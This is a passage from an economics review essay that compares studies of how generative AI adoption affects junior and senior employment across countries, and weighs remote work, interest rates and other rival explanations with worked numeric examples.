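where *λ* (lambda) is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors. Suppose that a junior yields a profit of $5,000 a year, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, 15 percent of juniors quit each year, and the interest rate is 5 percent. With *λ* at 0.2, the junior is worth $62,500. If remote work halves *λ*, the value drops to $50,000. If extra supervision also eats up the $5,000 of yearly profit, it drops to about $33,000.

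Firms in the model hire each type of worker in proportion to that type's value. If juniors start as two thirds of new hires, slower learning alone would therefore cut their share to about 62 percent.

Lambert and Schindler tested the idea on 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job postings. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

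They gave each occupation one score for how much of its work AI could speed up, and another for how often its job postings in 2021 and 2022 offered remote work. They then compared 2017–2019 with 2023–2025, to see whether the junior share of new hires had fallen more in occupations with higher scores. The table shows the change, in percentage points, that goes with a score one standard deviation higher:

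| | Comparing occupations within states | Comparing occupations within firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | −1.34 | −1.59 |
| AI exposure, with remote work included | −0.41 | −0.45 |
| Remote work alone | −1.69 | −1.88 |
| Remote work, with AI exposure included | −1.42 | −1.57 |

The AI score and the remote-work score each predict a decline when used alone. When both are included, the AI estimate shrinks by about 70 percent and the remote-work estimate by only about a sixth. The remaining AI estimate of −0.41 points is not statistically significant, but its margin of error runs from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 0.3, so the data do not rule out an AI effect almost as large as the original estimate.

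Comparing the two scores may also favor remote work, because its score reflects what employers offered, while the AI score reflects only what the technology could do. When two causes are correlated, an analysis can attribute the effect of the poorly measured one to the well measured one. To check this, Lambert and Schindler simulated a labor market in which only AI mattered, and added as much random noise to the AI score as it contained real information. They wrongly credited remote work in fewer than 5 percent of the simulations. But the simulations covered only random errors, and the gap between what AI could do in an occupation and what firms use it for is probably not random.

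Lambert and Schindler also looked at firms that had actually gone remote. Firms that advertised at least one remote or hybrid job in 2021 or 2022 later cut the junior share of their new hires by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more than firms with similar occupations that advertised none. They had no comparable measure of which firms adopted AI, and they do not claim to have ruled out strong effects of AI on the labor market.

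### The reply from payroll data

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation on their American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work reduced that gap only to about 15 points. When Brynjolfsson's team followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires.

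The study also looked separately at occupations that people cannot easily do from home. Some of these, such as bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks, are quite exposed to AI. Even within this group, employment of young workers grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher, so remote work can hardly be the main reason for the slower growth.

The studies may disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and sort people by job level, whereas the payroll study sorts them by age and overrepresents large employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues regard both sets of estimates as descriptive, so neither shows how much each cause contributed to the decline.

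### Could remote work produce the 41-country result?

Lambert and Schindler's criticism applies to research that compares occupations by AI exposure, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink compare companies by AI adoption. If the treated and control affiliates do similar work, their staff can work from home to a similar extent, and the effect of remote work largely cancels out.

Remote work could still explain the shift if companies that embraced it were also quicker to adopt AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that they were. The adopters' affiliates might then have lost juniors because fewer people were working in the office, rather than because of AI.

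Lambert and Schindler's estimates give a rough idea of how much remote work could matter. Suppose it lowers the junior share of new hires by 1.3 points, and 80 percent of adopters' affiliates offered it but only 50 percent of controls did. That would open a gap of about 0.4 points between the two groups. Even if all of the adopters' affiliates and none of the controls had gone remote, the gap would be 1.3 points, less than the 1.9 points in the 41-country study. The junior share of all staff should also fall more slowly than the share of new hires, since most staff joined earlier. But one remote job advertisement is a crude sign of how a company works, and companies that went fully remote may have cut junior hiring much more.

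Remote work could also increase the demand for seniors. If juniors need more supervision when they work from home, seniors have less time for other work, and the firm needs more seniors to make up for it. Most of the added seniors would be in AI-exposed occupations, because those are largely the ones people can do from home. So remote work fits the pattern of the shift, but the size of the shift is harder to explain this way.

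Under the study's estimates, the affiliate with 27.5 juniors and 72.5 seniors gains about five seniors. If each junior initially used 10 percent of one senior's time, that share would have to rise to about 28 percent for supervision to absorb all the additional senior time. Slower learning would also reduce senior growth, because fewer juniors would be ready for promotion. Remote work is therefore more plausible as a contributor than as the whole explanation.

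The pattern across countries does not help to separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Junior losses were somewhat deeper in richer and more digitized economies, but remote work is probably more common there too.

Timing could do more to separate the effects of remote work and AI. Remote work spread in 2020 and 2021, but in Lambert and Schindler's data its effect on junior hiring appears mostly after 2022, when the first companies were adopting generative AI. The two causes are hard to tell apart at those companies. But at a company that adopted AI in 2025, remote work should have lowered the junior share of its affiliates well before adoption, while any effect of AI should have come mostly afterward.

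Another test would compare adopters with non-adopters only among companies that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022. Chandar and Klein Teeselink have job postings that go back far enough for this, but they mention neither test in their abstract.

The study's instrument would remove the problem if it were unrelated to remote work. A schedule for reviewing software, like the one Raymond and Dillon used, would probably meet that condition, but a measure of how much a company already relied on cloud software would not, because companies that relied on it more could also switch to remote work more easily.

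### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Iscenko and Curto Millet, in *Looking for the Ladder*, object that the decline in hiring began too early for AI to have caused it. Both are economists at Google, which develops and sells AI. Using 238 million US job postings, they found that vacancies in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before the release of ChatGPT. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March.

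They argue that AI-exposed occupations are unusually sensitive to interest rates because of the industries they belong to. About 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. Vacancies in exposed occupations also fell more steeply in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

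Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have replaced juniors with AI so quickly. In the payroll study, almost half of the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, a version with data protection for companies, came out only that August. Firms might have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, but that cannot explain a fall in vacancies before ChatGPT existed.

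A general hiring slump can look like a problem specific to young people. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, in which all hiring stops for a year and nobody is laid off. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, because its oldest members turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups stay the same size, since younger colleagues age into them.

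If firms had become less willing to hire juniors in particular, junior vacancies should have fallen more than senior ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that both fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior vacancies stabilized sooner. Audoly and colleagues also found little sign of a distinct AI-driven decline in US postings. According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that postings in AI-exposed occupations fell relative to others after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for juniors.

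Software is an exception. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used the same source of US postings as Iscenko and Curto Millet and found that vacancies for junior developers fell by 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones, with no such fall in mechanical engineering. A general reluctance to hire beginners should have affected junior mechanical engineers too, although a slump confined to technology companies might have spared them. An average over all exposed occupations can easily hide a change of this size in one of them.

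The payroll data offer less support for interest rates as the cause. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, the gap of about 18 points for young workers barely changed. In their data, the occupations most exposed to AI are less sensitive to interest rates on average, partly because construction is very sensitive and has little exposure to AI. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work, because it is based on rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods.

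The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, after interest rates stabilized and began to fall. If expensive borrowing had been the main cause, the widening should at least have slowed by then.

The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the longer-run decline. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by about November 2022. The 17 points since then took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level.

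### Would a slump add seniors?

The timing objection is weaker against the 41-country study than against research that dates AI's influence from ChatGPT's release, because each company in the study has its own adoption date. If the junior share at a company's affiliates began to fall after the company adopted AI in 2025, the interest-rate increases of 2022 are unlikely to be the cause.

Early adopters are more of a concern. Those in Raymond and Dillon's study had already been hiring more than other firms, so their hiring may have had further to fall when the boom ended. Chandar and Klein Teeselink's data begin in January 2021, so there is no normal, pre-pandemic period for comparison. If adopters' affiliates hired unusually many juniors in 2021, a later fall in their junior share could simply be a return to normal.

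Interest rates could also affect adopters and controls differently through their parent companies. A parent that borrows in dollars may have had to cut its worldwide hiring budget while one that borrows in yen did not. Choosing controls whose parents are from the same country as the adopters' parents would reduce this problem.

A slump would lower the junior share for much the same reason as in Iscenko and Curto Millet's example, since juniors move up through promotion as well as getting older. Suppose that 15 percent of an affiliate's juniors leave each year and another 15 percent become seniors, while 10 percent of seniors leave. In a normal year, the affiliate hires enough people at each level to keep its staff constant. The first three rows below use these invented rates, and the last applies the study's estimates:

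| After one year | Juniors | Seniors | Total staff | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal hiring | 27.5 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 27.5% |
| Hiring halves at both levels | 23.4 | 70.9 | 94.3 | 24.8% |
| Hiring halves, and half as many people leave | 25.4 | 74.6 | 100.0 | 25.4% |
| The 41-country estimates | 26.7 | 77.4 | 104.0 | 25.6% |

A cut in hiring lowers the junior share even though the affiliate treats juniors and seniors alike, but it also reduces the number of seniors. If workers also become less willing to leave their jobs, as they have in the United States since 2022, the number of seniors grows by nearly 3 percent through promotions. The junior share then almost exactly matches the one implied by the study's estimates.

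A slump could shift the mix of staff toward seniors if firms stopped replacing juniors, but it would not increase total staff. If a slump had hit adopters harder, their affiliates should therefore have shrunk relative to the controls or, at best, kept pace. The evidence that they grew is only suggestive, which leaves some room for this explanation, but the growth in senior employment is much harder to reconcile with it.

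A slump in interest-sensitive industries also doesn't explain why senior staff would move into exposed occupations. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that from the third quarter of 2023, American employers shifted senior vacancies away from the jobs most exposed to AI, and did so earlier than for junior vacancies. Changes in vacancies may not match changes in employment, and foreign affiliates may differ from American employers in general. Still, if adopters' affiliates had merely followed the wider market, their senior staff would probably have moved away from exposed occupations.

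### Seniors hired away from other companies

AI adoption could also affect the control affiliates. If an adopter's affiliate in São Paulo recruits ten experienced adjusters from a nearby control affiliate, the gap in senior staff between them grows by twenty, because the control affiliate loses the ten workers that the adopter gains.

In the extreme case, the two groups are the same size and the adopters hire all their additional seniors from the controls. Senior employment would then rise by about 3.3 percent at the adopters and fall by about 3.3 percent at the controls. The study would report a difference of nearly 7 percent, even though the total number of senior jobs had not changed.

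Economists call effects of this kind general equilibrium effects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing Chandar and Klein Teeselink, include them among the difficulties of comparing adopters with non-adopters. But the controls probably employ only a small part of the experienced workers in any city, so most recruits would come from outside the control group. The risk is greatest for scarce specialists whom only a few multinationals employ.

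### Recent graduates

The pandemic also disrupted education, and employers may have found recent graduates less well prepared. In the payroll data, this possibility matters more than remote work or interest rates. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation cuts the gap for young workers from 18 to 9 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that this control may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that colleges teach.

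Affiliates in the same city recruit from the same graduates, so if graduates were less prepared, adopters and controls should both be affected. Firms would also hire experienced workers only in place of beginners, so weaker preparation, like a slump, does not easily explain five additional seniors.

If AI were keeping many graduates out of work, their unemployment should rise relative to other people's. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* cites Fairlie and Wu (2026), who found no significant relative increase among recent US college graduates. It also cites research on Germany by Arntz and colleagues, who found no statistically significant link between AI exposure and employment among people aged 20 to 29 after accounting for remote work and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause of young Germans' difficulties.

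These findings count against large national effects of AI, but they hardly test the 41-country study. If adopters' affiliates employ 5 percent of a country's juniors, a 3 percent fall in junior employment at those affiliates would remove 0.15 percent of the country's junior jobs. Even if nobody affected found other work, a change that small would be almost impossible to detect in national unemployment figures. Many graduates would instead take a job at another company, accept work that does not need a degree, or stay in education, so they would not count as unemployed.

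## Do other studies find the same?

Other studies mostly agree with *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* that AI adoption shifts employment away from juniors. They give much less support to its finding that senior employment grows, and they disagree about whether firms that adopt AI end up larger or smaller than they would have been without it.

Some of these studies compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not, as Chandar and Klein Teeselink do. Others compare occupations that are more and less exposed to AI, without data on which firms use it. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues do both in *Generative AI*, which the French central bank published in October 2026.

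| Study | Country | Measure of AI | Juniors or young workers | Seniors or older workers | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | 41 countries | Job advertisements involving generative AI | −3% | +6.7% | Modest growth (suggestive) |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | United States | Advertisements for staff to introduce generative AI | −9% | No break from earlier growth | Slightly lower, by implication |
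| Raymond and Dillon | Multinationals based in the Americas and Europe | GitHub Copilot licenses | Hiring of junior software engineers −40% | Hiring of experienced engineers unchanged | Technical staff unchanged after one year |
| Bonin and colleagues | Denmark | Official survey of firms | Sharper fall among young graduates | Staff older on average | −11%, with no change at larger firms |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | France | Exposure for hiring, a survey of AI use for total employment | Permanent hires aged 21–29: −28% in the most exposed occupations, −7.5% in the least | Smaller gap at older ages | No significant difference at intensive users |
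| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | United States | Exposure | Ages 22–25: 19% below where less exposed peers' growth would have put them | No comparable gap | No widespread job loss |

Some of these figures count staff and others count hires, and some sort people by job level and others by age.

### How far the balance shifted

The American study by Hosseini and Lichtinger is the closest in design to the 41-country study, because it also infers adoption from job advertisements and sorts workers by job level. They searched almost 200 million postings for words related to generative AI, then used a language model to judge whether each matching posting sought someone to introduce or run the technology. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had posted one such advertisement, and by March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms had done so. These firms made up 3.7 percent of the sample but about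 16 percent of its employment, so the average adopter was about five times as large as the average non-adopter.

From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at adopters as at other firms. At adopters, it began to fall behind in early 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. When Hosseini and Lichtinger counted time from each firm's own first advertisement, the decline started roughly two quarters after adoption and reached 8 percent after eight quarters. Senior employment at adopters kept growing on its earlier trend.

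This looks like a sharp disagreement with Chandar and Klein Teeselink, since juniors lose three times as much and seniors gain nothing. But both sets of estimates can be applied to the affiliate with 27.5 juniors and 72.5 seniors:

| | Juniors | Seniors | Total staff | Junior share | Juniors per 100 seniors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adoption | 27.5 | 72.5 | 100.0 | 27.5% | 37.9 |
| American estimates | 25.0 | 72.5 | 97.5 | 25.7% | 34.5 |
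| 41-country estimates | 26.7 | 77.4 | 104.0 | 25.6% | 34.5 |

The junior share falls by 1.8 percentage points in one study and 1.9 in the other. If the affiliate in the American row grew by 6.7 percent at both levels, it would have 26.7 juniors and 77.4 seniors, the same as in the 41-country row. The two studies therefore find about the same shift in employment from juniors toward seniors, but differ on whether adopters also grew by about 7 percent.

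Some of this close match must be luck, because the studies cover different firms and the 41-country data run about a year longer. But a second method gave a similar American result. Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally. They again found a drop of about 9 percent after six quarters. The 41-country estimates imply a drop of 9.1 percent in juniors relative to seniors.

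The studies also agree that junior jobs more exposed to AI fared worse. At American firms that adopted AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 7 percent relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025. Raymond and Dillon found a similar pattern within technical work. After a firm adopted Copilot, only the combination of being junior and writing a lot of code predicted a fall in hiring. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, and the share of junior technical hires who went into code-intensive roles fell from 72 to 52 percent.

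These results support one of the weaker findings of the 41-country study, that juniors shifted away from exposed occupations. But they are not fully independent of each other, because both American teams took their employment records from Revelio Labs. An error in how that company classifies junior jobs could affect both.

### Do other adopters add seniors?

Other studies offer less support for the 6.7 percent rise in senior employment, which could have arisen without AI. In the American data, senior employment had been growing faster since 2015 at the firms that later adopted generative AI than at other firms. If it also grew 3 percentage points a year faster at multinationals' adopting affiliates than at the controls, it would be about 6 percent ahead two years after adoption even if AI had no effect. The instrument and the choice of comparable control affiliates are meant to remove such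 differences, so the senior estimate depends heavily on how well they do so.

Two findings make an old trend a less likely explanation for the fall in the junior share. When Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for each industry's own trends for juniors and seniors, the balance between the two at adopters was stable from 2018 to 2022, apart from a brief dip in early 2021, and started to shift toward seniors only in 2023. Babina and colleagues found that at US firms that invested in earlier kinds of AI in the 2010s, juniors became a larger share of staff and middle managers and senior workers a smaller one, so companies that are quick to take up new technology do not always move toward seniors.

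Firms that adopted Copilot changed the kind of experienced engineers they wanted, not the number. Raymond and Dillon found that these firms looked for longer experience and higher degrees. The firms also made about 13 percent fewer external hires into experienced software engineering roles, while filling as many from inside as before, which may mean that knowledge of a firm's own systems became more valuable. Their total technical headcount did not change in the first year, whereas Business Standard reports that computer and mathematical roles grew at firms that adopted AI in the 41-country study.

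Both results could hold if companies moved senior technical work abroad, since the 41-country study counts only foreign affiliates. Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift of technical hiring from companies' home countries to India, their main offshore engineering hub, and found none. If anything, hiring slowed more in India. This is some evidence that relocation didn't cause the senior growth, but it covers only technical work and one country. The slowdown in India also raises the possibility that junior losses are larger at foreign affiliates than at headquarters, because companies tend to send well-defined programming tasks abroad.

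Timing is another possible explanation. Raymond and Dillon's data end in June 2025, and their main estimates describe the first year after a firm's software review. If firms want senior workers to check the work of AI agents, most of the growth in demand for them would have come later, as agents spread. The 41-country data continue to March 2026 and would include more of that growth.

The Danish results are harder to reconcile. Bonin and colleagues found that total employment at large adopters stayed on trend but shifted away from AI-exposed occupations. In the 41-country study, only junior employment seems to have shifted that way, while senior employment shifted toward exposed occupations. If seniors are nearly three quarters of staff, as the published estimates imply, their shift should outweigh the juniors', and total employment should move toward exposed occupations, not away from them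 as in Denmark. Danish firms may use AI differently, or the Danish data may include a larger share of the jobs that Chandar and Klein Teeselink call junior.

### Do adopters grow or shrink?

In Denmark, employment at firms that adopted AI fell below its earlier trend, relative to firms that didn't. Statistics Denmark has asked firms about their AI use every year since 2022, and the share using it rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025. Bonin and colleagues compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industries that reported no AI use. They measured each firm's employment against a projection of its trend from 2021 and 2022. Relative to non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6 percent below trend after two years and 11 percent below by late 2025.

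Firm size explains much of the conflict with the 41-country study. Danish adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees ended up roughly 15 percent below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. Multinationals are mostly large companies, so the larger Danish firms are the better comparison. The Danish study finds no change for those firms, and the 41-country study finds modest growth that it describes as only suggestive, so the two results may well be compatible.

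Firm size also affects what an average means. Suppose 90 small adopters have 30 employees each and ten large ones have 1,000 each. If the small firms lose 15 percent of their staff and the large ones lose nobody, the average firm shrinks by 13.5 percent, but only 405 of 12,700 jobs disappear, or about 3 percent. Most adopters can therefore shrink while the total number of people they employ barely changes. Bonin and colleagues give this as one reason why they see so little effect on total Danish employment.

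Among the fastest-growing small firms, adopters and non-adopters grew at similar rates. Among those with median growth or less, adopters grew more slowly. Perhaps a firm with plenty of customers uses AI to serve more of them, while a firm with flat sales uses it to avoid replacing people who leave. But a firm may also adopt AI to save money because it already expects a difficult year. About half of adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that large productivity gains caused the whole decline.

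Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the Danish gap. They note that a firm may decide on AI and on staffing as part of the same strategy. Their method also projects each firm's trend from 2021 and 2022, when many firms were still recovering from the pandemic. A firm that was rehiring quickly then would have a trend too steep to sustain. If the projection is too steep by 4 points a year, the firm will seem about 12 percent behind by the end of 2025, and the gap will widen steadily, as it does in Denmark. This would distort the comparison only if adopters' trends were more inflated than those of non-adopters. The two groups tracked their trends almost equally well before 2023, but that is a weak test because the trends were calculated from those years.

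In France, Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. Genre and Parpais, who analyzed a 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, report that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions such as administration. Comparing firms by how intensively they use AI makes sense when so many use it, because firms that still use none may be unusual in other ways. But many of the "other firms" also use AI, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

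American evidence on growth is more positive. Hampole and colleagues found that growth at adopting firms offset the jobs lost in exposed occupations, but they mostly studied AI from before ChatGPT. The American firms that spent the most on AI grew by about 10 percent after adoption, and their entry-level employment also rose, which is the main exception to the pattern for juniors. Heavy spending on AI may mean that a firm uses it seriously, but it may also mean that the firm has money to spend and is therefore likely to be hiring at every level.

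### Hiring and headcount

Several of the largest figures in these studies are for hiring. A year's hires are usually a small part of a firm's staff, so hiring can fall steeply before headcount changes noticeably.

In Raymond and Dillon's study, hiring fell sharply but headcount barely moved. Before adopting Copilot, the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. Adoption lowered this to about 39, the 29 percent fall in their main result. But the average firm had 8,000 employees, so 16 fewer hires came to about 0.2 percent of its workforce. A full year of such cuts would be less than 1 percent, and the study accordingly finds no change in technical headcount.

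Headcount also depends on how many people leave. In France, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative : 75 000 CDI en moins par an* (2026), permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, but the number of permanent contracts that ended also fell, by 23 percent. In the least exposed occupations, hires fell by 7.5 percent and contract endings by 6 percent.

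Take two groups of 100 young workers, one in exposed occupations and one in others, and let each start with 30 hires and 30 departures a year:

| | Hires | Departures | Change in staff over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, both groups | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| After, most exposed | 21.5 | 23.1 | −1.6 |
| After, least exposed | 27.8 | 28.2 | −0.4 |

The starting figures are invented and ignore workers moving between age groups, but the percentage changes are the French ones. A gap of about 21 points in hiring leads to a difference in headcount of only about one worker in a hundred. This is why recruitment in France can fall sharply with little change in employment at firms that use AI heavily.

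The declines in hiring and departures are connected. New employees leave more often than established ones, so a firm that hires fewer people will soon have fewer departures. People also stay in their jobs when other employers are not recruiting. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise found that juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, though the fall in hiring was considerably larger. People looking for a job find fewer openings, even though those who already have one may hardly notice the change.

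The French figures cover only permanent contracts. If employers switched to hiring beginners on fixed-term contracts because they were uncertain about the future, permanent hires would fall by more than total hires. The reported loss of about 75,000 permanent hires a year in exposed occupations also includes losses from the general slowdown. If hiring in those occupations had fallen by only 7.5 percent, as it did in the least exposed ones, about 20,000 of the 75,000 hires would still have been lost.

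In Denmark, after several years of low hiring, firms that had adopted AI had about 24 percent fewer workers with less than two years in the job than the trend predicted by late 2025. This gap was more than twice the one in total employment. Bonin and colleagues found that separations contributed little to the decline, that the workforce became measurably older, and that there was no response in wages. A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it slows recruitment, but this takes time, which may partly explain why the effect is so much larger in Denmark after almost three years than in studies that cover one year.

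### Young workers and junior workers

The best-known estimate in the field, from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is for workers aged 22 to 25. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers at a fixed set of firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

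The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by about four points in eleven months. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers. The study thus matches the others in finding that young or junior workers are faring worse, but a 19 percent gap for young people is hard to compare with a 3 percent fall for juniors.

One reason is that many juniors are older than 25. If people aged 22 to 25 hold 30 percent of junior jobs, and only they are affected, a 10 percent fall in their employment lowers junior employment by 3 percent. Employment in this age group also falls quickly when hiring slows, as in Iscenko and Curto Millet's example, because workers soon turn 26, but they can stay in a junior job for much longer.

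Sorting workers by age may also hide growth in senior employment. The older groups in the payroll data include department heads and 40-year-old assistants and clerks. If AI raised demand for department heads and lowered it for clerks, employment of 40-year-olds might not change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do find flat or rising employment, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to complement their work. This fits the idea that AI raises demand for some senior workers, but a separate count by job level would be much stronger evidence.

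French data show the same age pattern in a country with stronger protection against dismissal. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) puts the gap in permanent hiring between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 20.8 points for people aged 21 to 29, and at 3.8 points in an older group. The age pattern alone does not prove that AI is the cause. A general slump in office work should have reduced hiring at all ages, but employers who cut back often stop recruiting beginners first.

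Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and give several reasons for caution. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. AI-exposed occupations are also overrepresented in their sample, which includes only firms that survived the whole period. But they cite a study by Tucker that found consistent patterns by age and exposure in US government records. The data also show no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Total employment at the firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

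### Exposure and adoption

Raymond and Dillon argue that studies contradict each other partly because of two opposite errors. Economists who compare occupations by their exposure to AI risk blaming it for slumps that hit the exposed occupations for other reasons. Those who compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't risk crediting it with growth that was already under way.

Their own data contain both problems. Firms that later adopted Copilot were already growing faster before it existed, and the wider slump accounted for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. These problems can make results differ widely. Suppose AI really lowers employment by 2 percent, a slump lowers it by another 6 percent in exposed occupations, and adopters would have grown 5 percent faster than other firms anyway. A simple comparison of occupations would then show a fall of 8 percent, while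 a simple comparison of firms would show a rise of about 3 percent.

Raymond and Dillon avoided both errors by using the timing of scheduled software reviews as their instrument. A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals after it, so it is unlikely that they simply coincided with budget cuts. Of the studies compared here, theirs offers the strongest evidence that AI itself reduced junior hiring, though only for one product and one kind of work.

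The 41-country study also uses an instrumental variable, so it should suffer less from this problem than a simple comparison of firms. Any remaining error would make adopters look as if they were growing, and growth is where the study's results differ most from Raymond and Dillon's. A firm-wide error would raise the estimates for juniors and seniors together and leave the ratio between them almost unchanged, so the evidence for a shift toward seniors is stronger than the evidence for growth in their number.

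Comparing occupations by their exposure to AI has the advantage of including new firms, firms that use AI without advertising it, and firms that lose business to adopters. If an insurer uses AI to win customers from a rival, a comparison of the two firms shows growth at the adopter, although the industry may employ no more people than before. A comparison of occupations would also count the rival's losses.

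Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the differences in AI adoption between American occupations. Studies that use these scores can therefore miss real effects or find effects that don't exist.

That may help explain why Audoly and colleagues found so little sign of AI in US job postings. A change limited to juniors can also be hard to see in an average. If a quarter of the postings in exposed occupations are for junior jobs and these fall by 10 percent, total postings fall by only 2.5 percent, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Job postings can show an effect when researchers know which firms use AI. Raymond and Dillon found that technical postings fell after firms adopted it, and that firms took no longer to fill them. This suggests that firms wanted fewer people, rather than that they had trouble finding them.

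Klein Teeselink has used both measures. His 2025 study of the United Kingdom compared firms by how exposed their workforces were to AI, and found that more exposed firms hired less. Hosseini and Lichtinger count it among the studies that connect generative AI with falling junior employment. In the 41-country study, which compares firms by adoption, he and Chandar find that juniors still do worse but that total employment may grow. The two results need not conflict, since an exposed British firm may have hired less out of caution without using AI.

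Survey evidence from Europe raises a different doubt, about whether AI has changed people's work enough to affect employment. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries. Overall, 12 percent used generative AI for their job, but the share varied from under 3 percent in some countries to about a quarter in others. Henseke compared workers in similar occupations across countries with different levels of adoption. If AI were changing jobs, accountants, for example, should have reported more lost or new tasks in high-adoption countries than in low-adoption ones. He found no clearly detectable difference.

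Most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, when an effect would have been hard to see. In Denmark, about 8 percent of chatbot users reported new tasks because of AI. If the same were true of the 12 percent of workers who used AI across Europe, only about one worker in a hundred would have reported new tasks because of it. The questions were also about new technology in general, so changes caused by other software would have obscured those caused by AI.

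Henseke surveyed people who already had jobs, while Hosseini and Lichtinger found tasks disappearing from advertisements for junior jobs. An employer can keep its current clerks' duties the same and still change the duties it advertises, or hire no replacement, when one of them leaves.

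## Can senior employment keep growing if fewer juniors are trained?

Companies that adopt AI seem to want more senior workers, but most seniors learned their work in junior jobs. An insurance adjuster can spot a suspicious repair bill because she handled hundreds of ordinary ones as a beginner. If companies hire fewer beginners now, they will have fewer experienced people to choose from later.

Much of what she learned is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people cannot fully put into words and mostly pick up by working with someone who has it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) gives the example of investment banking, where filling in a financial model is standardized work but choosing the right model takes judgment. AI seems to threaten the standardized work first. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that young workers' employment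 has declined in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, the kind that can be written in a manual. But doing that work is often how beginners get to work alongside people with judgment.

### From junior hires to new seniors

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry hires 100 juniors a year, and that 40 of them become seniors after eight years. The rest leave or never move up. Seniors work for another 20 years, so the industry has 800 of them. In year 0, employers cut junior hiring by 10 percent and keep it there:

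| | Junior hires | New seniors | Total seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 40 | 800 |
| Year 0 | 90 | 40 | 800 |
| Year 7 | 90 | 40 | 800 |
| Year 8 | 90 | 36 | 796 |
| Year 17 | 90 | 36 | 760 |
| Year 27 | 90 | 36 | 720 |

The number of new seniors each year stays the same until year 8, when it falls by 10 percent. The total number of seniors falls much more slowly, by 4 a year, or half a percent of the original 800.

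The 3 percent fall in junior employment that Chandar and Klein Teeselink estimate would have a smaller effect. If juniors kept leaving and moving up at the same rates, employers would eventually hire about 97 a year, and about 39 of them would become seniors. But the study also estimates that adopters employ 6.7 percent more seniors. If senior employment rose by that much across the industry, there would be 854 seniors, and employers would need about 43 new ones a year to maintain that number. They would have to promote 44 percent of their juniors instead of 40 percent. That seems manageable, although they would also need to find the first 54 additional seniors.

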